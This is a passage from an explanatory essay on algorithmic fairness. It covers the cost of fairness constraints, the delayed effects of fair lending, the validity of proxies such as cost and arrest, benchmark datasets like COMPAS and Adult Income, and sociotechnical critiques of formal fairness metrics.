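The court could also give up on equal true positive rates and lower Group A's false positive rate to 10%. If it canceled three-quarters of Group A's flags at random, it would flag 50 of the group's harmless members instead of 200, and nobody in Group B would be worse off. But it would miss 225 more reoffenders, so the harm would fall on the public instead.

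### What the constraints cost

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimate that cost for decisions about release before trial. They assume that a court wants to maximize

violent crimes prevented − c × people detained

where c is the cost of one detention, measured in crimes. If c is 0.25, the court is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. It then does best by detaining everyone whose risk is at least 25%, whatever their race.

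Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule generally has a different risk threshold for each race. In one of the paper's examples, the court detains Black defendants whose risk is 20% or higher and white defendants whose risk is 10% or higher. It therefore releases a Black defendant with a 19% risk and detains a white defendant with an 11% risk. For every 100 such pairs, the court should expect eight more violent crimes than if it detained the higher-risk person in each pair.

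Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied this reasoning to data from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute. They estimated that under demographic parity, 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the safety-maximizing rule would release, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%. They acknowledged that a rule based only on safety can produce stark racial disparities, though it holds everyone to the same standard. Their calculation treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, and it ignores long-term effects.

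In lending, Hardt and colleagues compared the profit under several rules with the most a lender could earn by choosing the best cutoff for each race:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because it prevents the lender from using its more accurate predictions about white borrowers. These figures are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting a real lender's losses. The paper counts default on any account, which had a rate of about 18% at a commonly used cutoff, while the chance of default on a new loan was about 2%. The paper uses the higher rate because it makes the differences between definitions easier to see.

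Unlike equalized odds, demographic parity forces some errors that better prediction cannot remove when base rates differ. Dai and Xiao cite a proof that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 30 points in the invented city. Even if a court knew the future, flagging 350 people in each group would mean 150 mistakes in each, an error rate of 15% in both.

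In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani dispute the common belief that accuracy and fairness necessarily conflict. According to Dai and Xiao, they found in several public policy tasks that reducing gaps in true positive rates after training left the share of flags that were correct almost unchanged.

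This is compatible with the large losses in Broward County, because the two studies impose different conditions and measure different losses. Small changes to a cutoff can also have little effect. If a program with 100 places replaces five people who have a 51% chance of needing it with five who have a 49% chance, it will reach, on average, 0.1 fewer people in need. The loss grows when the condition forces the program to choose people much further from the cutoff.

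Dai and Xiao go further and say that equalized odds and equal opportunity often cost little or nothing, citing Hardt and colleagues among others. But in the credit example, equalized odds cost the lender about 20% of its maximum profit, and equal opportunity cost it about 7%.

### How equal lending can lower credit scores

All these drawbacks concern the immediate results of a decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study what happens to borrowers afterward. In their model, a bank knows how likely people with each credit score are to repay, and sets a cutoff for each group to maximize profit. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. People who get no loan keep the same score on average. The researchers judge a policy by the average change in score across the whole group, including those who get no loan.

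Suppose that when a loan is repaid, the bank earns $1,000 and the borrower gains 50 points, and that when a borrower defaults, the bank loses $4,000 and the borrower loses 100 points. The bank has 1,000 customers, 100 of them from a disadvantaged group. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of repaying | Disadvantaged group | Everyone else | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in score |
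|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 720 | $500 | +35 |
| 70% | 30 | 0 | −$500 | +5 |
| 40% | 50 | 180 | −$2,000 | −40 |

With no constraint, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 20% of the disadvantaged group and 80% of everyone else. The disadvantaged group's average score rises by 7 points.

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. The bank could comply by lending less to the larger group, but it would give up more profit than it loses on bad loans to the smaller, disadvantaged group, so it lends to 80% of both. In the disadvantaged group, the loans now reach 30 people with only a 40% chance of repaying, of whom about 12 repay and 18 default. The group's average score falls by 3.5 points, even though it received four times as many loans.

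Liu and colleagues call a fall in the average "active harm". They prove that demographic parity causes it if the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the customers and if lending to that group at the rate the bank would otherwise choose for everyone else would lower the group's average score. If the group in the example made up 30% of customers rather than 10%, the worst loans would cost the bank too much, so it would lend to half of each group. The disadvantaged group's average would then rise by 8.5 points, more than it would without the constraint.

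Equal opportunity does slightly more damage in the original example. To give the same share of would-be repayers a loan in both groups, the bank must lend to about 85 people in the disadvantaged group, and the average score falls by about 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues show that neither definition is always better, since equal opportunity helps in some cases where demographic parity harms. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, if the bank would otherwise approve a smaller share of that group overall but a larger share of its would-be repayers.

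Without a fairness constraint, the bank never causes active harm in this model, but only because the model assumes that any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. In the example, a loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to be worthwhile for the bank, but only about a 67% chance to raise the borrower's score on average. A lender that made its money from late fees might not meet this assumption.

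The case for a constraint is stronger when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chance of repaying. If the 50 people rated at 40% really had a 90% chance, demographic parity would raise the group's average score by 19 points. So whether the constraint helps can depend on errors the bank doesn't know about.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead raising the disadvantaged group's scores as much as possible within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the original example, the bank would lend to the 50 people in the group most likely to repay. That would raise the group's average by 8.5 points at a cost of $15,000, whereas demographic parity costs $75,000 and lowers the average. Unlike equalizing lending rates, this approach requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers.

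The paper also reports simulations with credit scores from 2003 that fit the theory. The simulations rely on assumptions about how loans change scores rather than following actual borrowers, so we can't use them to estimate how often a fairness rule has backfired. A credit score also leaves out much of what a loan does for someone. A borrower who buys a car to get to work may be better off even if she later misses payments.

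### Feedback over longer periods

Liu and colleagues study a single round of decisions, partly because other economic changes may matter more over longer periods. Other models give different results. In one they cite, by Hu and Chen, demographic parity in a temporary labor market leads to lasting equality in the permanent one. A constraint that looks like a disadvantage at first could therefore help later if it gives people a chance to improve their prospects.

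Feedback can also change the records without changing anyone's behavior. Liu and colleagues describe a model by Ensign and co-authors in which police watch high-crime neighborhoods more closely, and so record more crime there. A tool trained on the new records would then send even more police to the same places.

Later research follows decisions over many rounds. Among the studies cited in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), one examines whether groups keep using a system over time, and another examines how fair decisions affect people's qualifications in the long run. A third connects feedback to the impossibility theorems by considering how an institution's decisions may change people's behavior and so bring the groups' base rates closer together. To bring them closer on purpose, the institution would have to know how people will respond, which it may not be able to learn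 from past records alone.

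## Whether the data measure the right thing

Every definition, theorem and repair so far has depended on correct records of people's outcomes and groups. In the invented city, police rearrest 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B. Suppose 500 people in each group reoffend, and police catch all of them in Group A but miss 300 in Group B. Suppose also that the tool flags those 300 at the same rate as the other people in Group B whom police don't rearrest.

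| | Group A | Group B, by arrests | Group B, by actual offenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 75% |

The tool violates predictive parity and catches different shares of reoffenders in the two groups, but an analyst who has only the court's arrest records would see parity and equal shares. The analyst would also not know that the true base rates are equal, which means that the impossibility theorems no longer explain the gap in false positive rates.

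### Constructs and measurement models

Social scientists have long had methods for this problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies them to computer systems. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, a defendant's risk of reoffending or how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Researchers infer it from things they can observe. A measurement model is the set of assumptions that connect the construct to those observations.

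The simplest way to measure a person's socioeconomic status is to use their recorded income. This assumes that status is the same as true income, and that the records show true income. The first assumption fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. The second failed in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 a month, on March 30 and then on April 29, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and would get less help.

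Collecting more data helps only if the errors cancel out. If each measurement of someone's height is the true height plus a random error that averages to zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, and men overstate it by more. A million profiles would give a precise estimate of the average height difference between men and women, but that estimate would be too large.

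### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the construct hasn't changed. Construct validity is the degree to which the measure captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. Several of their examples concern "value-added" scores, which rate teachers by changes in their students' test results.

| Check | Question | Example |
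|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measure stay the same if the construct does? | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Income ranks a chief executive above a barista in status, as most people would expect. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover all the relevant aspects of the construct, and only those? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation. |
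| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid capturing something else? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Measured height should partly predict weight. |
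| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers have reason to believe about the construct? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, though students from wealthy families are an exception. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Districts fired teachers over low scores, and schools began to "teach to the test". |

None of these checks gives a simple pass or fail, and some can mislead. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores that predict arrests, but this would only show that the scores share an assumption. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends the framework beyond scores about people to language models that researchers use as judges.

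Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness itself as a construct whose meaning people dispute. They argue that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values, though they seemed to disagree about measurement. Better data could show how closely arrests match offenses, but couldn't settle whether equal error rates matter more than equal predictive values.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

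A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing someone cares about. Many American health systems have programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools.

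The software used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital in the study treated the prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients at the 97th percentile or above for the program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

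An auditor who tested the software on costs would have found little wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. If R is the score, Y the outcome and E the average, the relevant condition is

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, white)

The software roughly satisfied this condition when Y was cost and violated it when Y was illness. The results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' illness. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, jobs and childcare, and to Black patients' experiences with doctors.

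The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation ranked people by their actual illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance. For a more practical test, the researchers trained three new predictors on two-thirds of the data and tried them on the rest:

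| What the software predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, without any fairness constraint. The patients selected under the new target accounted for less of the hospital's spending and more of the illness among its patients. The new target is still imperfect because it counts only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, so it may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

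Doctors' decisions did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tested a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They began an unpaid collaboration to develop a better predictor and hoped to include it in a later version. The paper does not show that any correction reached patients.

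### Arrest as a proxy for crime

COMPAS's documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. This definition counts false arrests and misses every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest. The same problem affects the data used to predict recidivism. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. She said that three past arrests were a sign of real trouble for a white man, but for a Black man they suggested only that he had been living in the city, where police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things.

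Arrest data can also err in the opposite direction from this example. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that the chance that a violent crime leads to an arrest varies substantially by place and type of offense. For assault and robbery, arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, possibly because police put less effort into solving the least serious violent crimes against Black victims. Arrest records could therefore understate some violence by Black offenders while overstating their share of minor crime. The link between race and arrest also changed depending on which crimes the researchers included, so a court couldn't fix the records with one standard correction.

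*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) cites several studies which argue that reoffending is impossible to measure, and that using arrests or convictions instead makes existing fairness tests unreliable. A court can still draw useful conclusions if it can put an upper limit on the error. In the invented city, if police missed at most 300 of Group B's reoffenders, the tool's true positive rate for that group is between 30% and 60%, on the same assumption about whom it flags. Bao and colleagues describe related proposals to test how results change with different amounts of error. The limit of 300 is hard to justify, because nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare with the arrests.

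### Missing and unreliable group labels

Group labels can be wrong too. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they labeled Black. The COMPAS data have no category for Pacific Islanders and list "Hispanic" as a race, although a person can be both Hispanic and Black.

Often the data have no labels for protected attributes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that most of the world heavily regulates the collection and use of these attributes, and quotes research that found such information "extremely difficult for practitioners to even procure". *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reports that popular fairness datasets contain nothing about religion or belief. European data protection law generally bans the use of such sensitive data, but the paper finds that the law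 doesn't fully explain which attributes researchers neglect. A privacy rule can therefore prevent an auditor from finding discrimination against the people the rule protects.

Some auditors guess the missing labels from facts such as where people live. Suppose an auditor does this for the invented city and is wrong about one person in five in each group, and her mistakes are unrelated to whom the tool flags. The group she labels A is then 80% Group A and 20% Group B. She finds flagging rates of 44% and 26%, a gap of 18 points, when the true gap is 30. If her mistakes were related to the flags, she could overestimate the gap instead.

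An auditor can also work without labels by looking at what influences a decision. If the word "Woman" in the name of a chess club changes a hiring recommendation, that is a warning sign whether or not anyone recorded the applicant's sex. But this method works best when the bias appears in something a person can recognize, and it doesn't show how many people the bias affects.

### How convenient datasets shaped the field

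Researchers who compare fairness methods need public data on people that includes outcomes and protected attributes. COMPAS and Adult Income met these requirements early, and both became standard tests. Bao and colleagues describe how a dataset becomes hard to replace after an influential paper uses it, because later papers repeat the experiment to compare results and reviewers come to expect it. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment during peer review, while getting access to criminal justice data can take months.

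Under that pressure, people stop looking closely at the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that researchers had used the files as they were, apparently without checking them for processing errors, and that one such error had inflated the reoffending rate. One of Bao's co-authors several times reviewed papers that treated a "high-risk" score as the result a defendant would want, because the dataset calls it the "positive" label. In such a paper, equal opportunity protects people who reoffend rather than people who don't.

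Researchers have continued to use COMPAS despite its known flaws. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts Bao and colleagues' objections but uses the data anyway, because it improves on a method that earlier researchers had tested on them. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025) also uses COMPAS as its "real-world dataset".

Some of the unfairness that researchers report may also come from how they run their experiments. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained many models on the COMPAS data and found that each group's error rates varied greatly from one model to another. Combining the models left a gap between groups of only about 2 to 3 percentage points in false positive rates. A paper that tests only a few models can therefore report a large disparity, or a large improvement, partly by chance. This finding concerns models that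 researchers train on the data, so it doesn't affect ProPublica's results for the COMPAS score itself.

Adult Income has a different problem, which is its high income cutoff. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 300 fairness papers that use the dataset, which comes from a 1994 census survey. The task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The median income at the time was $26,000, and only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than the cutoff. A program that always guessed "less" would be right about nearly nine in ten people in each group. A standard model was therefore 85% accurate overall but 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women, whereas models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

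Ding and colleagues tested how much the cutoff mattered by tracing the records back to the census, recovering people's exact incomes, and repeating the experiments with cutoffs from $6,000 to about $70,000. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. The small loss of accuracy that Feldman and colleagues found when they repaired Adult Income's data might therefore have been larger with a more typical cutoff.

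Ding and colleagues also built new datasets from a larger census survey, covering every state from 2014 to 2018. Adjusting a model's decisions to achieve demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than one point in some states and by close to five in others, and a model that met the condition in one state could violate it in another. More data did not remove disparities either. The true positive rate was 11.5 points lower for Black people than for white people in the 1994 data, which covered about 50,000 people, and 14.8 points lower in the 2018 data, which covered about 1.6 million. The comparison is rough because $50,000 was worth less in 2018.

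The new datasets make experiments more reliable, but they too exist because the census had already collected the data. No employer or court needs to guess whether a census respondent earns more than $50,000. When researchers use a ready-made dataset, the outcome to predict and the groups to compare are already chosen. Working with it earns them credit for closing gaps between those groups, but not for asking whether the outcome is the right one or for studying a harm that nobody recorded. This can happen without bad faith, because each researcher has a good reason to use the data that everyone else uses.

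### Whether explicit measures make errors easier to correct

Defenders of formalization can reply that people found these errors because someone had written the measures down. Researchers could not have used 3.7 million patients to test a doctor's private sense of who needed help. Public data also let people find ProPublica's mistake and the effects of Adult Income's cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues say their results suggest that "label biases are fixable". The 84% reduction is strong evidence that a better target can sometimes do more than a fairness constraint.

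The health care industry had long been open about predicting cost, and an actuarial review had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. But the error of using cost to measure health needs came to light only when outside researchers could compare the software's predictions with medical records. Most developers of commercial systems don't give outsiders that access, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may be less cooperative. Correcting a proxy also requires a second source of information about what it is meant to measure, and this would be just as true of a proxy for human influence over institutions. The hospital had blood tests and blood pressure readings. For crime, the closest equivalent is to ask people about offenses that police never recorded, which gives a better count but depends on honest answers.

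## What the formal models leave out: abstraction traps and the sociotechnical critique

Even with perfect records, judges decide whom to release or jail, and they respond to the same risk score in different ways. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment before trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Narayanan quotes a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, which found that this was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the assessment was more racially biased than judges' own discretion. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants.

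For example, suppose judges in a rural county and an urban county each release half of their defendants. After both counties introduce the score, the rural judges release 70% and the urban judges 55%, regardless of race.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 |
| Urban county | 500 | 500 |
| Released before the score | 700 (50%) | 300 (50%) |
| Released after the score | 905 (65%) | 345 (58%) |

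A seven-point gap appears across the two counties, although each county's judges treat both races alike. An auditor who tested only the score would miss the cause, because both counties use the same score.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces this kind of oversight to abstraction, the basic technique of computer science. Programmers describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. But a court that uses a score is a sociotechnical system, in which software, people and rules together determine what happens. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of that whole system, and they describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they leave out parts of it.

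### The five traps

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that ought to be fair. Developers usually judge a model by how accurately it turns facts about people into predictions. Fairness researchers also considered the data and the groups in it, but they usually left out the person who acts on the prediction. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30% of Group A and 30% of Group B. If judges follow 90% of those recommendations in Group A and 60% in Group B, and release everyone else, they detain 27% of Group A and 18% of Group B, so the vendor can't guarantee equal treatment by equalizing the tool's recommendations.

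As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for designing the human and technical parts of a system together. They concede that nobody can model everything, but they ask designers to include at least one social element, such as judges' responses, and to state what a fairness guarantee covers. Modeling judges' responses means accounting for why they override an algorithm's scores as well as how often. Narayanan cites research in which judges often overrode scores for moral reasons that the designers had left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In another study he cites, 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked.

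The portability trap arises because programmers value reusable code. Predicting a new arrest, a loan default or a bad hire is the same task in a machine learning library, and researchers have written fairness modules meant to fit around any classifier. Each module depends on assumptions about its setting, such as that the records are close to the facts that matter, or that the groups are basically alike for the purpose of the decision. An assumption that holds for a lender may fail for a court. Selbst and colleagues compare this with French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, whose engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity. They recommend that developers write down a tool's intended uses and limits, and expect even code labeled "fair" to need changes when it moves to another industry or another court.

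People fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. In American law, reasons and procedure often matter as well as outcomes. An employer may fire a worker for poor performance but not because of her race, though she loses her job either way. Context also determines which mistakes matter. If a résumé screen wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses her chance at the job, but if it wrongly accepts her, the employer only conducts an extra interview. In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. People also still disagree about what counts as discrimination, so anyone who fixes a definition in code takes a side.

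For this trap, Selbst and colleagues draw on Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how groups with different interests shape a technology until the dispute over it ends. A dispute can end without solving the original problem if someone redefines that problem to fit an existing solution. For example, developers might consider fairness settled once the software contains a formula for it. Selbst and colleagues would keep the question open until more of the people affected have had a say, and would give defense lawyers a formal way to contest a score in front of the judge.

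A new tool also changes the people around it, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference by a private company. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A score used in sentencing measures only dangerousness, so judges may come to give the other reasons less weight. Defendants may lie when the COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of their friends have been arrested. The remedy is to run pilot studies and plan for a change of purpose. For example, a newly elected government might keep people in jail with a tool that was meant to help release them.

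The solutionism trap is the assumption that the best answer involves technology. A team that starts with a prediction model and gradually expands it to cover more of the court never considers having no model. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could instead release, by default, everyone charged with a nonviolent crime. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest going through the traps in reverse order, so that a team first asks whether to build anything and last asks whether the model includes the right people and data. Where the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, the team can move on to the remaining questions.

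The paper argues from examples and earlier sociology and doesn't measure how often fairness research falls into each trap. Its advice is also open-ended, since a critic can always name something a model left out. The Kentucky result is more persuasive because the omission there changed who was released.

### Comparing decisions with an ideal world

Fazelpour and Lipton explain misguided repairs with a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a just society and judges the real one by its distance from that picture. Non-ideal theory starts with an actual complaint, looks for its causes and asks who should put it right. They consider most fairness metrics to be ideal theory on a small scale, and their argument has three premises:

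1. A fairness metric measures how far decisions are from a world in which groups are equal in some respect.
2. Gaps of the same size can have different causes, which call for different repairs by different people.
3. The metric does not identify the causes or the people responsible.

If so, a decision-maker who shrinks the gap may leave the injustice as it was or make it worse.

University admissions in the United States illustrate the second premise. Demographic parity fails between white and East Asian students and between white and Black students. The first gap favors East Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, whereas discrimination helped produce the gap between white and Black students. A rule requiring equal rates would treat both gaps as the same fault.

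For the conclusion, Fazelpour and Lipton cite an experiment with records from a graduate program in computer science. The researchers tested methods that must equalize admission rates for men and women without using gender. Such a method finds substitutes for gender, and here it favored applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields such as machine learning. In this invented version, the program originally admits 20% of women and 30% of men in each field:

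| | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 90 | 18 | 27 |
| Women, machine learning | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 40 | 12 | 18 |
| Men, machine learning | 80 | 24 | 12 |
| All women | 120 | 24 | 30 |
| All men | 120 | 36 | 30 |

The adjusted system admits a quarter of the women and a quarter of the men, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it admits half as many women to machine learning, the field with the fewest women, and within each field a man is still one and a half times as likely as a woman to get in.

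Anyone who breaks the figures down by field can see this, so the example mainly shows the danger of a crude metric. Responsibility is a harder question. Suppose an employer's applicants from one group have weaker qualifications because their schools failed them. Ideal theory usually assumes that everyone does their duty, so it offers little guidance on what the employer owes when the schools have not done theirs. The causal definitions of fairness don't settle this either, because tracing how race affects a prediction doesn't determine who should interrupt the effect.

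Fazelpour and Lipton still consider metrics useful as warnings that something needs investigation. Ideals also still have a role in non-ideal theory, as hypotheses about what might help, and people should revise them if they don't help.

### Formalism as a way of thinking

*Algorithmic Realism* (Green and Viljoen, 2020) criticizes how computer scientists learn to reason. It starts from the premise that a method can only account for what it can represent. Computer scientists represent a problem as inputs, outputs and a goal. They also tend to regard their work as neutral, judge algorithms by internal measures such as accuracy, and assume that algorithms suit every problem. But a system's effects often depend on politics, institutions and people's reactions, which this representation omits. An algorithm can therefore be excellent by its developer's standards and still do harm that those standards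 can't reveal.

Road planning is one of their examples. For a century, planners have used models that assume more road capacity reduces congestion. But drivers respond to faster roads by driving more, and the congestion returns.

Green and Viljoen add that fairness metrics can't fix this problem, because adding a metric, which they call "formalist incorporation", leaves the way of reasoning unchanged. In one case, families blocked the use of an algorithm, and the researchers responded that they could model the families' "legitimate concerns" as further objectives. In another, the main response to Buolamwini and Gebru's study of facial analysis was to make the products less biased by gender and skin tone. One effort to do so targeted homeless people of color for facial images. Equal accuracy doesn't limit what police do with facial recognition, and it may make the technology look more legitimate.

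As an alternative, Green and Viljoen propose "algorithmic realism," named after legal realism in American law. In the late 19th century, judges tried to deduce their decisions from general principles. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court used the principle of freedom of contract to strike down a limit on working hours. Legal realists replied that such principles could support more than one outcome, and that judges should consider how their rulings affected people. Realism gave lawyers additional tools without abolishing formal reasoning, and Green and Viljoen want algorithmic realism to do the same for computer science. In slides on this theme, Green puts three steps before the choice of a prediction problem: identify a problematic situation, diagnose it, and develop strategies for reform.

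The legal history shows what kind of change Green and Viljoen want, but it is not evidence that the change would make algorithms less harmful. Their claim about incorporation also covers different kinds of failure. Adding drivers' responses to a traffic model should improve its forecasts. But if the families objected to losing control of the decision, adding another objective would not have answered them, because the researchers would still have decided how much it counted. Green and Viljoen also say that formalism is not inherently bad and that nobody could distribute water or run a school system without it.

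### Whether an algorithm can be fair

A category error is the mistake of giving something a property that things of its kind can't have, as if someone asked how much a promise weighs. Narayanan thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is effectively a mistake of this kind. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Fairness concerns how people are treated.
2. An organization determines that treatment through its policies, officials and appeals as well as its software.
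3. The statistical properties of the software are only loosely related to what happens to people.

The question could then be about the software's statistics, which provide little information about fairness, or about the organization, which nobody can judge by examining the software alone.

Kentucky supports the third premise, and so do some hiring tools. Reporters tested a product that scores job applicants from videos and found that the same video got a much higher score when they added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to it. A product like that could give every group the same average score and still treat all applicants badly. Employers also use such tools mainly for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centers, so the indignity falls mostly on poorer people. A fairness test of a single tool can't detect this pattern, because people in better-paid jobs don't appear in the tool's data.

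Taken literally, the conclusion goes too far, because it would make testing software for fairness pointless. Mechanics have good reason to test brakes, even though good brakes alone don't make a car safe. The hospital software that used cost to measure need would have understated Black patients' illness even if every doctor and administrator had behaved perfectly. Narayanan can accept this, since the textbook he co-wrote treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination in the wider system. His argument does rule out certifying an algorithm as fair. It also counts against measuring the wrong object, but not against measurement itself, since the Kentucky finding came from comparing release rates.

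### Stating goals before comparing policies

Someone has to state a goal before a developer can train a model to pursue it. Narayanan doubts that officials can usually state one, drawing on a 1959 paper about "muddling through" by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that officials discover what they value by choosing between concrete policies. In his view, they cannot rank their values first and then find the policy that best serves them, because how much of one value people will give up for another depends on the particular choice in front of them. Officials can also agree that a policy is good without agreeing on the goal it serves.

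The model by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in which a court sets how many violent crimes a detention must prevent to be justified, shows the difficulty. A county council might declare that preventing one violent crime is worth four detentions, then change its mind when it sees the list of people it would have to jail. On Lindblom's account, the council had no way to know its own preference until it compared actual policies, so changing its mind isn't inconsistent.

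If officials can't state a goal, developers may choose one for them, perhaps because it is easy to program. Goals can also be adopted with little public debate. Narayanan says this has happened in organ transplants, where algorithms have put goals such as saving the most lives ahead of other moral considerations.

Lindblom's argument is a serious objection to fixing a goal at the start and optimizing for it. It is weaker against modeling in general, because a developer could build several versions and let the council revise the goal after seeing whom each would detain. Narayanan suggests combining the two tasks in roughly this way.

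He also wants researchers to quantify more of what they now leave to intuition. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. The result is open to dispute, because people who have never been in jail may misjudge what it is like. But the study shows that critics can use numbers to challenge detention itself as well as its unequal distribution.

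### The case for formal work

Abebe and colleagues agree that technology can't end injustice, but they think mathematical work can support people who want deeper change. It can diagnose a problem, force people to clarify their goals, show what technology can't do, and draw attention to an old injustice.

Latanya Sweeney provided one diagnosis when she found that ads about arrest records appeared more often in searches for first names common among Black Americans. Buolamwini and Gebru's study did more than Green and Viljoen's account suggests. Microsoft and IBM reported improving their products, but later research and campaigning also led to limits on facial recognition, and several American cities banned police from using it. The same kind of measurement therefore helped both people who wanted to improve facial recognition and people who wanted to end its use.

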